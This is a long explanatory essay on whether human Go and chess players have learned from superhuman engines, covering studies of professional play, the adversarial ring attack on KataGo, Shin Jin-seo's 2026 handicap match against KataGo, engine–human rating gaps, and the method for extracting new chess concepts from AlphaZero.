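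One reason may be that chess players had less left to learn than Go players. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was far weaker than professionals, whereas chess engines had been stronger than any human for a decade by the time AlphaZero appeared. The data also end in 2021, which leaves little time for a new style to produce better results. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because a surprising sacrifice can lower Stockfish's evaluation by a few centipawns and still win the game.

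The clearest sign that players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas involves its habit of pushing rook's pawns, the pawns at the edges of the board. Sadler and Natasha Regan's *Game Changer* (2019), a book about AlphaZero's games, has a chapter on using these pawns to attack the king. In the Grünfeld Defence, an opening, Black develops a bishop to g7, and White can attack it by advancing the h-pawn. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* dates a sharp rise in the use of one such line to 2019, when top players were starting to use neural-network engines widely.

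The idea already existed, but newer engines rated it more highly than older ones had. Players may have learned the idea from AlphaZero's games, or they may have seen their own engines recommend the move and memorised what came next. Telling which would require checking whether the same players also find the advance at the right moment in positions they haven't prepared.

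## Do experts understand what engines show them, or copy it?

Go professionals certainly copy openings from engines, but it is harder to tell how much they understand of what they copy. As with AlphaZero's queen retreat, playing the right move doesn't show that a player understands it.

### Five tests of understanding

Suppose an engine has taught a player to invade one kind of corner early in the game. We can ask five questions about this player, roughly in order of difficulty:

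1. Can the player repeat the invasion in the position from the lesson?
2. If the opponent leaves the known sequence, does the player find a good reply?
3. Does the player invade at the right time in a new position, with different stones nearby?
4. Can the player explain why the invasion works?
5. Can the player say in advance when it will fail?

Using the invasion well in a new position is the best sign that a player has learned a concept. The order isn't strict, though, because a player can have a concept without being able to explain it, or explain it without having it. To predict when the invasion will fail, a player has to know what it depends on, and memorising a move or a slogan isn't enough for that.

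### Did professionals just memorise the engine's moves?

Shin and colleagues, who found the sharp rise in the quality of professionals' early moves after 2016, ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain it. In one, they removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of their data, and found that the quality of the rest had risen in much the same way. If players had only memorised KataGo's first choices, their other moves would not have improved.

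Shin and colleagues also looked at moves 21 to 60. Nearly every whole-board position was new by then, so players could hardly have memorised the best moves. They split the moves into groups of ten and report improvement in the groups up to move 50.

Another test measured how players reply when both are following a memorised sequence and their opponent departs from the engine's first choice. They then have to reply without a memorised move, and these replies improved too.

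The researchers then checked whether players had already seen some of the moves counted as new on an engine at home. They generated 600,000 moves of engine play and added them to the database as if they predated superhuman AI. Professionals still seemed to leave known sequences earlier than before. This check is fairly weak, because 600,000 moves make only 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, and a player exploring at home could follow many others.

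Together, the tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players learn a script and are lost without it, but players may still be relying on a more flexible kind of memory. A competitive Go player argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences for one corner, rather than whole boards, and that the corners hardly affect each other early on. In one of the player's own practice games, the whole-board position had been new since move 7, yet by move 36 both sides had still played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

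Arithmetic supports this objection. Someone who knows ten sequences for each corner can combine them in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways, before counting different orders of play. Many of those boards would not be in the database, even though the player already knew every sequence on them.

The other tests have a similar weakness. According to the same critic, engines almost always rate more than ten early moves about equally, and professionals know most of them, so a memorised second choice counts as a move that differs from the engine's. A departure from the engine's first choice also doesn't have to surprise anyone. In Shin and colleagues' example, the players take the same point in each of the four corners. Black's second stone is the supposed deviation, and White replies by taking the last free corner, which a professional can do without much thought. At a match rate of 40 per cent per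 move, only about 6 per cent of games would get through three moves without a deviation, so many of the replies in this test probably come very early.

None of the tests could have shown that players can explain the idea behind a move, because the researchers only had records of where the stones were played. A player with a reliable feeling for good moves would pass every test without being able to explain the moves.

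The critic also concludes that engines have had minimal effect on how well people play, because the improvement stops at about move 60, when the memorised patterns run out. That is probably too harsh, since the earlier South Korean study found improvement up to roughly move 100, and measures based on the chance of winning can miss improvement late in a game. On the critic's home computer, White's estimated chance of winning from an empty board is 60 per cent with 7.5 bonus points for moving second and 44 per cent with 6.5, so one point changes it by 16 percentage points. Once one side is far ahead, a one-point mistake barely changes the chance of winning, so these measures would hardly register that a player had stopped making such mistakes. Still, many middle games are close, and a large improvement there should have been visible.

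### Fewer openings

Professionals' openings have become more alike, as we would expect if players were copying engines. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For each game, it recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first quarter of the board where the players fought, and treated these as a standard pattern. Before 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total. After engines became available, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37 per cent. One pattern that almost nobody had played before reached 18.7 per cent by itself.

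The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here each s is the share of one pattern. The index, H, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. If all patterns were equally common, there would be 1/H of them, so the rise is equivalent to professionals going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

This can be true even though Shin and colleagues found more novelty after 2016, because they looked at whole boards. Players who choose from fewer patterns in each corner can still combine them in ways nobody has recorded.

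Professionals might all play the same openings because they understand them. The engine rates the new patterns as more balanced than the old ones, with neither side gaining much, and a player who understood this would switch too. Choi and colleagues believe that understanding matters, because the strongest players changed most. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns that the top tenth of players began, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that, because engines don't explain their moves, it takes a very strong player to see why a pattern is good and how to continue from it.

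The strongest players follow the engines most closely, but the figures don't show why. These players may understand more, or they may memorise more because they face the best-prepared opponents. Professionals also began to spend less time on standard patterns and more on later moves, as we would expect if they were playing the patterns from memory.

### What the players say

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the engine's suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with a professional average of 28.5 per cent, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The average may be out of date, since the website Live in the Future traces it to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League.

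These match rates are weak evidence of understanding, because a strong player who had never seen an engine would still match its moves more often than a weak player would. The rates also depend on method. The 40 per cent that Shin and colleagues found for professionals since 1950 is higher than Shin Jin-seo's rate, perhaps because they counted only the first 60 moves. Shin Jin-seo also differs from the engine on more than three moves in five, which leaves plenty of room for his own judgement.

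Players' own accounts are more informative. MIT Technology Review interviewed several players for a February 2026 article, and Matovic's *Article* (2026), a computer chess forum thread, quotes parts of it. Lee Sedol, who learned Go as an art, objected that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". A top player named Kim described learning from AI as developing a "gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players had not yet deduced the general principles behind AI moves.

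If Nam is right, professionals can't yet explain much of what they have picked up, though they may be able to use it. A gut feeling that leads them to good moves on unfamiliar boards would still count as a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense.

In July 2026, KataGo surprised Shin Jin-seo by leaving the known line with the third move of their first match game. He said that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. He evidently knew more than the moves he had prepared, since the newspaper reported that he got through the opening without a mistake. But losing his preparation hurt him. The lead he had from a two-stone head start gradually shrank, and a slight error at move 90 then led to his defeat.

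### Do players stop thinking for themselves?

Some players worry that engines are making people worse at learning. The critic of Shin and colleagues suspects that typical experts only memorise superficially what an engine shows them. The critic's example is an old acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server. The acquaintance credited studying with AI and explained the method in detail, but turned out to be using an engine in every game. The critic writes that such cheaters often believe they are still choosing their own moves and learning from them, when they nearly always play the engine's first suggestion.

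Most students don't cheat, but they can easily mistake recognising a strong move for being able to find it, because the move often looks obvious once an engine has shown it. Students who review every game with the engine running may never notice the difference. The critic is tempted to stop thinking whenever the program is on.

These are anecdotes, and cheaters are poor evidence about professionals, who have to play without help. The critic also knows players who have clearly used AI to improve, and considers it an open question how they differ from those who haven't.

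Copying can also come before understanding. Go students copied openings from masters long before there were engines, and often learned what the moves were for only when an opponent answered unexpectedly. Copying may even be necessary when the old rules are wrong, because a player who refuses to try a forbidden move until it makes sense might never learn that it is good. In a December 2025 lecture reported by Asia Business Daily, Lee recalled that students learn never to play certain moves, which AI plays without hesitation, and concluded that people were trapped by fixed ideas.

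We can't tell from game records how often professionals come to understand the engine moves they copy. A strategy for beating KataGo, however, is a clear example of a machine's idea that people learned and used independently.

### A machine's trick that people learned

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go engine KataGo by having it play a fixed copy of the engine. The program learned only from its own side of these games, so it became good at exploiting KataGo without becoming good at Go, and amateurs can beat the program.

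The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won about 97 per cent of games when KataGo was playing at a level well above any human's. When KataGo ran ten million simulations before each move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

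Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the records of these games and then used the strategy without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the strategy against several more engines.

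This is better evidence of learning than anything in the professional game records. Pelrine had to respond to whatever the engine played, and he succeeded against a program that the attack was not designed for, so memorised moves can't have been enough. People can also explain the strategy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is consistent enough for people to easily tell a novice how to defend against it. People can also predict when it will fail, since an opponent who notices the danger to the ring can escape.

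The idea was probably easier to learn than most of what engines can teach. It combines surrounding and capturing, which every Go player knows, and it exploits a weakness in certain programs but doesn't improve anyone's ordinary play.

An earlier attack by the same team, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, was harder to copy. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a person who had never played Go before the project could beat the attacking program but couldn't beat KataGo by imitating that program. The attack may have relied on quirks of the network that a person can't see, or the novice may have lacked Pelrine's skill.

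### A gap in the engine's knowledge

The ring attack also showed that engines far stronger than any human can fail to learn things that amateurs pick up easily. Developers had seen a similar gap with ladders, the long chains of captures that AlphaGo Zero mastered late. People quickly learn how ladders of any length work, but Facebook AI (2019) reported that its program ELF OpenGo seemed to need extra training for each additional length.

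From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved engine, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the continued training on ring positions by KataGo's developers, and the researchers attacked a version from May 2024. For the second, they trained an engine through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built an engine with a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They trained new attackers against all three engines. The results below are for engines running 65,536 simulations per move.

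| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 78% |

The extra training helped but didn't remove the weakness. One attacker beat the engine from the nine-round experiment in 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. All three attackers in the table still used rings, and human experts could carry out several of the new attacks themselves. The researchers also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The weakness persisted in the different network, so the researchers suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter such strategies.

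To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, then failed when the shape changed. Critics accuse Go players of doing the same with engine openings. Players who rely on KataGo to judge a position with a ring in it will repeat its mistake unless they know that it misjudges such positions.

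## Has human learning narrowed the gap to the machines?

Go professionals play better openings than they did before AlphaGo, and elite chess players have become slightly more accurate since the 1990s. These improvements don't necessarily mean the gap has narrowed, because the machines have kept improving too. In Go, the best human is further behind the best program than Lee Sedol was in March 2016, though the gap may have narrowed somewhat since the end of 2017. In chess, the gap has almost certainly grown.

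### Getting better without getting closer

Suppose a player is 400 points below an engine on a shared Elo scale. The player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 0.091

or about 9 points in 100 games. Over the next ten years the player gains 100 points and the engine gains 200. The player would now score 64 points in 100 games against their younger self, which is a big improvement. But the gap to the engine has grown to 500 points, and the expected score has fallen to

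1 / (1 + 10^(500/400)) = 0.053

The gap shrinks only if the person gains more points than the machine does.

Something like this happened in Go, but much faster. Lee won one of his five games against AlphaGo, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 240 points, though five games are far too few for a reliable estimate. By October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version Lee played by 100 games to none, and DeepMind rated it more than 1,400 points higher. Ratings from games between related programs may exaggerate such differences, but no professional could have improved nearly that much in 19 months.

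Games played on equal terms can't measure a gap this large, because a player who loses all 100 games could be 1,000 rating points behind or 2,000. Go players have long solved this problem by giving the weaker side a head start and seeing how big it has to be to make the games close.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he took Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. White normally receives about 7.5 points, called komi, for moving second, but KataGo received only half a point.

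Shin chose these terms himself. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can now beat AI in an even game. He expected to be the favourite with three stones and thought two would give him a chance.

The head start was worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and 18.5 according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Either is a lot at this level. In *go lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, considers even a one-point mistake almost severe for a player like Shin. At the start of the third game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99 per cent. But engines calculate this chance as if both sides will play equally well from then on, so the estimate did not make Shin the favourite.

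Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds for each move. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds and could not search during Shin's turns. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, but it is an automatically written news brief and so a weak source. An enthusiast could own such a machine, but it can probably run tens of thousands of simulations in 20 seconds.

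In the first game, the third move, which ended Shin's preparation, also made him suspect that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves. According to Morse, Shin defended too much at first and then attacked too much to compensate. He resigned after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

Two days later, Shin steered play in one corner into the "flying knife", one of the longest and most complicated standard sequences. It fills a large area, which leaves a stronger opponent less room to catch up. Professionals still make mistakes in it after years of study, but Shin had memorised the correct moves from KataGo and made none. KataGo cannot account for an opponent's preparation, so it plays as if the opponent has to work out every move during the game.

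The rest of the game was much harder. KataGo put Shin under pressure in the middle game, and he told reporters that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He kept his lead and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes.

The third game had no major fight, and Shin won by 11.5 points. Morse told Lantz that Shin sometimes gave up a little of his lead to simplify the position.

### How many points did KataGo recover?

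Subtracting the winning margin from the head start gives the number of points KataGo made up. In the second game it made up between 17 − 4.5 = 12.5 and 18.5 − 4.5 = 14 points, and in the third between 5.5 and 7. In the first, Shin resigned, so KataGo made up more than the whole head start. The average is therefore at least 12 or 13 points per game, a little less than the 14 points Morse gives as the value of a full stone.

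These figures suggest that Shin would have lost all three games without a handicap, as he had predicted. Even the 7 points he lost in his best game would normally decide an even game between professionals. Morse points out that moving first is worth about as much, so in theory Shin could have kept the third game close by taking Black with no komi. Morse doesn't really believe this, and there is reason to doubt it. A player with an 18-point lead can give up points for safety, and Shin gave up some of those 7 points to simplify the game. In a closer game he would have had to keep them, which would have meant accepting the complicated fights he was trying to avoid.

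KataGo also didn't play the way a strong player should when giving a handicap. It has a mode for such games, which its developers trained by matching copies that run many simulations per move against copies that run few. The stronger copies learned which risky moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse believes this mode was off or turned down in the match. The sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and next time they may turn the mode on and let KataGo think during Shin's turns.

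The 20-second limit may also have mattered. Some people ran KataGo at home for longer during the second game and got different moves in the big fight. Nobody knows whether those moves would have changed the result.

### Was it the first human win?

The headline of 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) credits Shin as the first human to break through the KataGo "wall". PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* dates the first human victory over KataGo to 21 July, although Shin had already won on 19 July.

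These headlines could easily mislead readers into thinking that people have caught up. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes Shin's achievement more carefully as the first win over KataGo in an official game, albeit with a two-stone head start. People had already beaten Go programs without a head start. Lee beat AlphaGo in an even game in March 2016, after three defeats (Fortune, 2016), and Kellin Pelrine later beat KataGo repeatedly with the ring attack.

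Shin won by playing good Go from a favourable position. According to Morse, he didn't use the ring attack or anything like it, so the result is much better evidence about human skill than Pelrine's wins were.

### Earlier handicap games

The earlier games were too different from Shin's match to show whether the gap has shrunk. We could say it had if professionals needed, for example, three handicap stones a few years ago and two now.

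Lee played three games against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN, in December 2019, just after announcing his retirement. He won the first with a two-stone handicap after HanDol missed a fairly simple capture, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with two stones again. HanDol received the full 7.5 points of komi in the handicap games, 7 more than KataGo did, so Lee's head start was about 10 to 11.5 points, compared with 17 to 18.5 for Shin.

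Professionals also play casual online games against FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90 per cent of these games when it gives its opponent two stones, and slightly fewer against the very best players.

In April 2026, organisers in Seoul arranged seven games between an AI program and different professionals, and planned to change the handicap by one stone after each result. A press release on StartupRecipe lists the settings, including a single graphics card for the program and only five minutes of main time. According to *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a forum thread that appears to be about this event, the humans lost with five stones and won with four. One poster thought the professionals had played the five-stone games badly.

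| Games | Human's head start | Human's thinking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and HanDol, 2019 | Two stones, full komi to HanDol | Two hours, then overtime | One win each |
| Professionals and FineArt | Two stones | One minute per move | FineArt wins about 90% |
| Seoul test, April 2026 | Changed after each game | Five minutes, then overtime | Humans lost at five stones, won at four |
| Shin and KataGo, July 2026 | Two stones, half a point of komi | Five hours, then 30 seconds per move | Shin won two of three |

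The April and July figures in the table are not comparable enough to show that the gap halved. Shin is much stronger than most professionals, and he had hours to find moves that the players in April had to find in seconds. The programs and their settings also differed.

The comparison with FineArt is more informative. If Shin had only a 10 per cent chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two of three would be

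3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that he faced the same odds as a typical professional against FineArt. His skill and the extra time are both obvious explanations. The money may have helped too, since he earned 50 million won for each win on top of his fee, and a car for winning two.

### Has the gap in Go shrunk?

The gap between the best human players and the best program has almost certainly grown since March 2016, when Lee won a game against the best program of the day without a handicap. Ten years later, a player whom Morse calls clearly the strongest in history needed a two-stone handicap to win.

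Most of that growth happened by the end of 2017. The gap may have shrunk since then, but I would not conclude much more from the record, because nobody played a comparable match against a program like AlphaGo Zero at the time.

Morse believes KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, partly because the top programs can barely beat each other. If so, the machines have at most about 14 points left to gain, and people could catch up a little just by continuing to learn. This is a plausible but weak reason to expect the gap to narrow, because programs that learn through self-play can share blind spots, as the ring attack showed. Two of them could play a very close game while both missed something important.

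Learning from engines clearly helped Shin in at least one game, where he used KataGo's own answers to get through the flying knife, though this was mostly memory. Morse, a teacher, thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo throughout the match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of two very different positions was better. This is a surprising opinion from one person, but if it is right, Shin can still learn something from KataGo that doesn't depend on computing speed.

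People may also have caught up with an older machine. Shin might be able to match the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, but DeepMind never released it, so he can't play it to find out.

### Ratings of people and engines in chess

Chess has far more data, but the ratings are harder to compare than they look. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2016 with 2840 points and leads it now with 2804. The best engines on the computer list kept by CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, had roughly 3400 points in 2016 and have about 3650 today. Simple subtraction gives a gap of about 560 points then and 850 now.

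Neither figure means much by itself, because the two lists come from separate groups of players. The testers could add 500 points to every engine's rating without changing any of their predictions. The last major match between a person and an engine was in 2006, when world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost two games to Deep Fritz and drew the other four.

Changes over time are a better guide, because adding the same number to every engine's rating doesn't affect how much the best one gained. The best engines gained about 250 rating points in ten years, while the top human rating fell slightly. By the Elo formula, today's best engine would score about 81 points in 100 games against the best engine of 2016.

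This comparison has problems too. Carlsen's lower rating doesn't prove that he plays worse, since human ratings are also relative. Engine testers often start games from lopsided openings because the best engines would otherwise draw nearly every game, and this can widen the rating gaps between engines. A gain of 250 points against other engines may make little difference against people, who were already losing almost every game.

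Still, people could have kept up only if all of these corrections were very large and pointed the same way. Engines have become much stronger since 2016, and the accuracy studies found no comparable improvement among top players. The gap in chess has therefore almost certainly grown, though nobody can say by how many human rating points.

### Giving a grandmaster a piece

Chess engines can also give their opponents a head start by beginning without a pawn or a piece. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, with a different handicap each time, each smaller than a full piece. Nakamura drew three games and lost one. In 2020 Komodo started without a knight against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, who won the match by five points to one.

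No engine then seemed able to give a grandmaster a knight and still win. Developers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero for these games, and Leela now regularly beats grandmasters in fast online games after starting without a knight. Other versions start without a rook or even the queen, and anyone can play them on the website Lichess.

This does not directly measure how much the gap has grown since 2020. Smerdon had more time per game than players usually have online, and a grandmaster with little time is much more likely to lose the advantage of an extra piece. Leela's special versions also learned to keep the position complicated and set traps that a perfect opponent would avoid but a person often won't. An ordinary engine chooses moves assuming that its opponent will reply well, so when it starts a knight down it often allows exchanges that bring it closer to defeat.

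KataGo apparently lacked the equivalent skill when it played Shin. A Go program better trained for handicap games might beat him even after giving him two stones, without being stronger than KataGo in an even game.

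## How were new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero?

Go and chess professionals have mostly had to guess the ideas behind an engine's moves. Schut and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that could explain its plans. They kept the patterns that another program could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. Their method builds on earlier work that looked mainly for ideas people already had.

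### Probing for known concepts

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is that layer's latent representation of the position. The weighted sums that McGrath and colleagues used to recover human chess concepts from these lists are linear probes:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the latent representation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant.

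To look for a concept, researchers first need a function that scores it in any position. For the bishop pair, the function gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations, to match this function as closely as possible on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero's network. They then tested the probe on other positions. If it still predicted the concept well, the layer contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

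They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. Many concepts were hard to recover until about 32,000 training steps out of a million, then quickly became easier. Within the trained network, accuracy usually rose over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off.

A probe can find only concepts for which someone has written a function. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 of these functions and took others from Stockfish. If AlphaZero had an idea that no player had named, nobody could label the positions that contain it to train a probe. The levelling off suggests that the later layers either choose moves or compute something that these functions don't cover. The researchers also split the network's activity into recurring components without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

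### Choosing plans to compare

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's move choices instead of human labels. They had it play 1,308 games from various openings and compared the final network with an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. They kept the 3,974 positions in which the two networks chose different moves. A 75-point advantage gives an expected score of about 0.61 per game under the Elo formula, although Schut and colleagues give 0.68 in their 2023 version. The earlier network was therefore already very strong, and AlphaZero learned whatever changed its choice of move in these positions late in training.

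When a later network disagrees with an earlier one, that doesn't always mean its move is better. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and compared the networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez opening. One network gave a particular reply a probability of 92.8 per cent. Another gave it 5.5 per cent and strongly preferred a different move that experts consider just as good.

From each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line, made up of the moves it selects for both sides, along with many worse lines. Schut and colleagues used a worse line only if its estimated value, on a scale from −1 to +1, was at least 0.20 below that of the preferred line, or if the search had visited it clearly less often. They followed the lines for five or ten positions. For the longer lines, they also used worse lines that branched off from the preferred one after a few moves.

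Comparing whole lines lets the method pick up plans that take several moves, such as AlphaZero's queen retreat. The preferred line might, for example, increase piece activity or prevent the loss of a piece.

### Finding the vector

A concept vector is a direction in the latent representation. Multiplying it by a position's numbers and adding up the results gives the position a score, much as a probe does. Schut and colleagues looked for the smallest vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse lines at every step:

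minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the latent representations of positions in the preferred and worse lines. T is the number of steps, j is the step at which a worse line branches off, and J is the latest such step. If the preferred line prevents something, the inequality is reversed. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising it pushes most of them to zero, which is how the method tries to remove everything irrelevant to the concept.

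A vector of zeros solves the problem as written, since it satisfies all the inequalities and minimizes the objective. But it is useless because it gives every position a score of 0. A working version has to require the preferred line to outscore the alternative by some margin, and the example below uses a margin of 1.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and we compare two lines over two steps:

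| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (2, 5, 6) | (3, 3, 2) | (−1, 2, 4) |
| Step 2 | (4, 6, 3) | (3, 4, 4) | (1, 2, −1) |

If only step 1 mattered, the smallest vector would be (0, 0, 0.25), because the third number differs most and 0.25 × 4 = 1. But at step 2 this vector scores the preferred line 0.25 lower than the worse one. The smallest vector that works at both steps is (0, 0.5, 0). It scores the preferred line 2.5 and 3, and the worse line 1.5 and 2. The second number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the method treats it as the reason for the plan.

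The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each, while a single starting position supplies no more than about 60 inequalities. With so many numbers to adjust, they could almost always find a vector that satisfies all the inequalities, even if there was no idea behind the plan. Finding a vector is therefore very little evidence of a concept, so the method relies mostly on later filters to identify which vectors represent concepts.

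The researchers first tested the method on concepts they could label. In one of the two layers they later searched, vectors for the presence of a piece satisfied the inequalities in 99 per cent of unseen cases. The figure was 92 per cent for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles and 76 per cent for Stockfish's measures. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. When the researchers shifted AlphaZero's latent representation slightly in the direction of a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This shows that the network uses the direction to choose moves, which a probe can't show, but the experiment covered only known themes.

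### Can another network learn it?

The teachability filter tests whether a vector applies beyond the position it came from. Schut and colleagues searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes, which are positions where the same vector scores the preferred line above a worse one at every step. Some positions will pass by chance. If each of five comparisons were a coin toss, one position in 32 would pass, or more than 900 of the 30,000.

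They then chose a student for each concept from the versions of AlphaZero saved during training. It was the latest version whose first-choice move agreed with the final network's on less than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The student trained on some of the prototypes by reducing

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student)

where π stands for a network's move probabilities and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes that the student had not seen. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison.

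In the examples the paper plots, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. It kept vectors whose prototypes share something that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples. The figure depends on the 20 per cent rule for choosing a student, so it is not an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable. The test also measures only whether the student agrees with AlphaZero, not whether it wins more games.

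Students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did. Prototypes may therefore be better training material regardless of the concept they illustrate. However, according to the 2023 version, these students improved most on positions that matched their own concept, which is better evidence that the concepts are distinct.

### Do human games contain it?

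An idea that was new to an earlier AlphaZero may be familiar to every grandmaster. The novelty filter therefore compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from each and ran them all through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

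novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that bring each combination closest to the vector. Each term is the remaining error, so a positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games approximate the vector better than those from human games.

The vector in the earlier example was (0, 0.5, 0). If k is 1 and the main human direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the closest match leaves an error of 0.16. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.09, and the novelty score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

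The second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidate vectors, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 (about 1.7 per cent) would pass both.

The novelty filter selects vectors that are more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in grandmasters' games. It could therefore accept an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use, or reject a new idea that arises in ordinary-looking positions. The comparison also favored AlphaZero's games, because the vectors came from them. It would help to know how the filter scores concepts that every grandmaster knows, such as the bishop pair.

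### What the rank comparison shows

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing ranks. The rank of a set of positions is the number of independent directions needed to describe their latent representations. For example, points on a flat sheet of paper have rank two, even if each point has three coordinates.

| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
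| Input to the network | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into a part that suggests moves and a part that predicts the result, and layer 23 is the first layer of the part that suggests moves. At layer 19, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than those from human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. The researchers treat the number of dimensions, called the rank, as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't.

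The extra dimensions don't seem to come from more varied input, because both sets contain the same number of positions and AlphaZero's have a slightly lower rank at the input. But the comparison is weak evidence of new knowledge. A direction can add to the rank while making almost no difference to any move, and it may reflect an unusual arrangement of pieces rather than an idea. AlphaZero's network also learned from AlphaZero's own games, so we would expect it to make finer distinctions between positions of that kind. A network that learned from grandmasters' games might show the opposite. The totals also don't show how far the two sets overlap, and human games may well contain directions that AlphaZero's lack.

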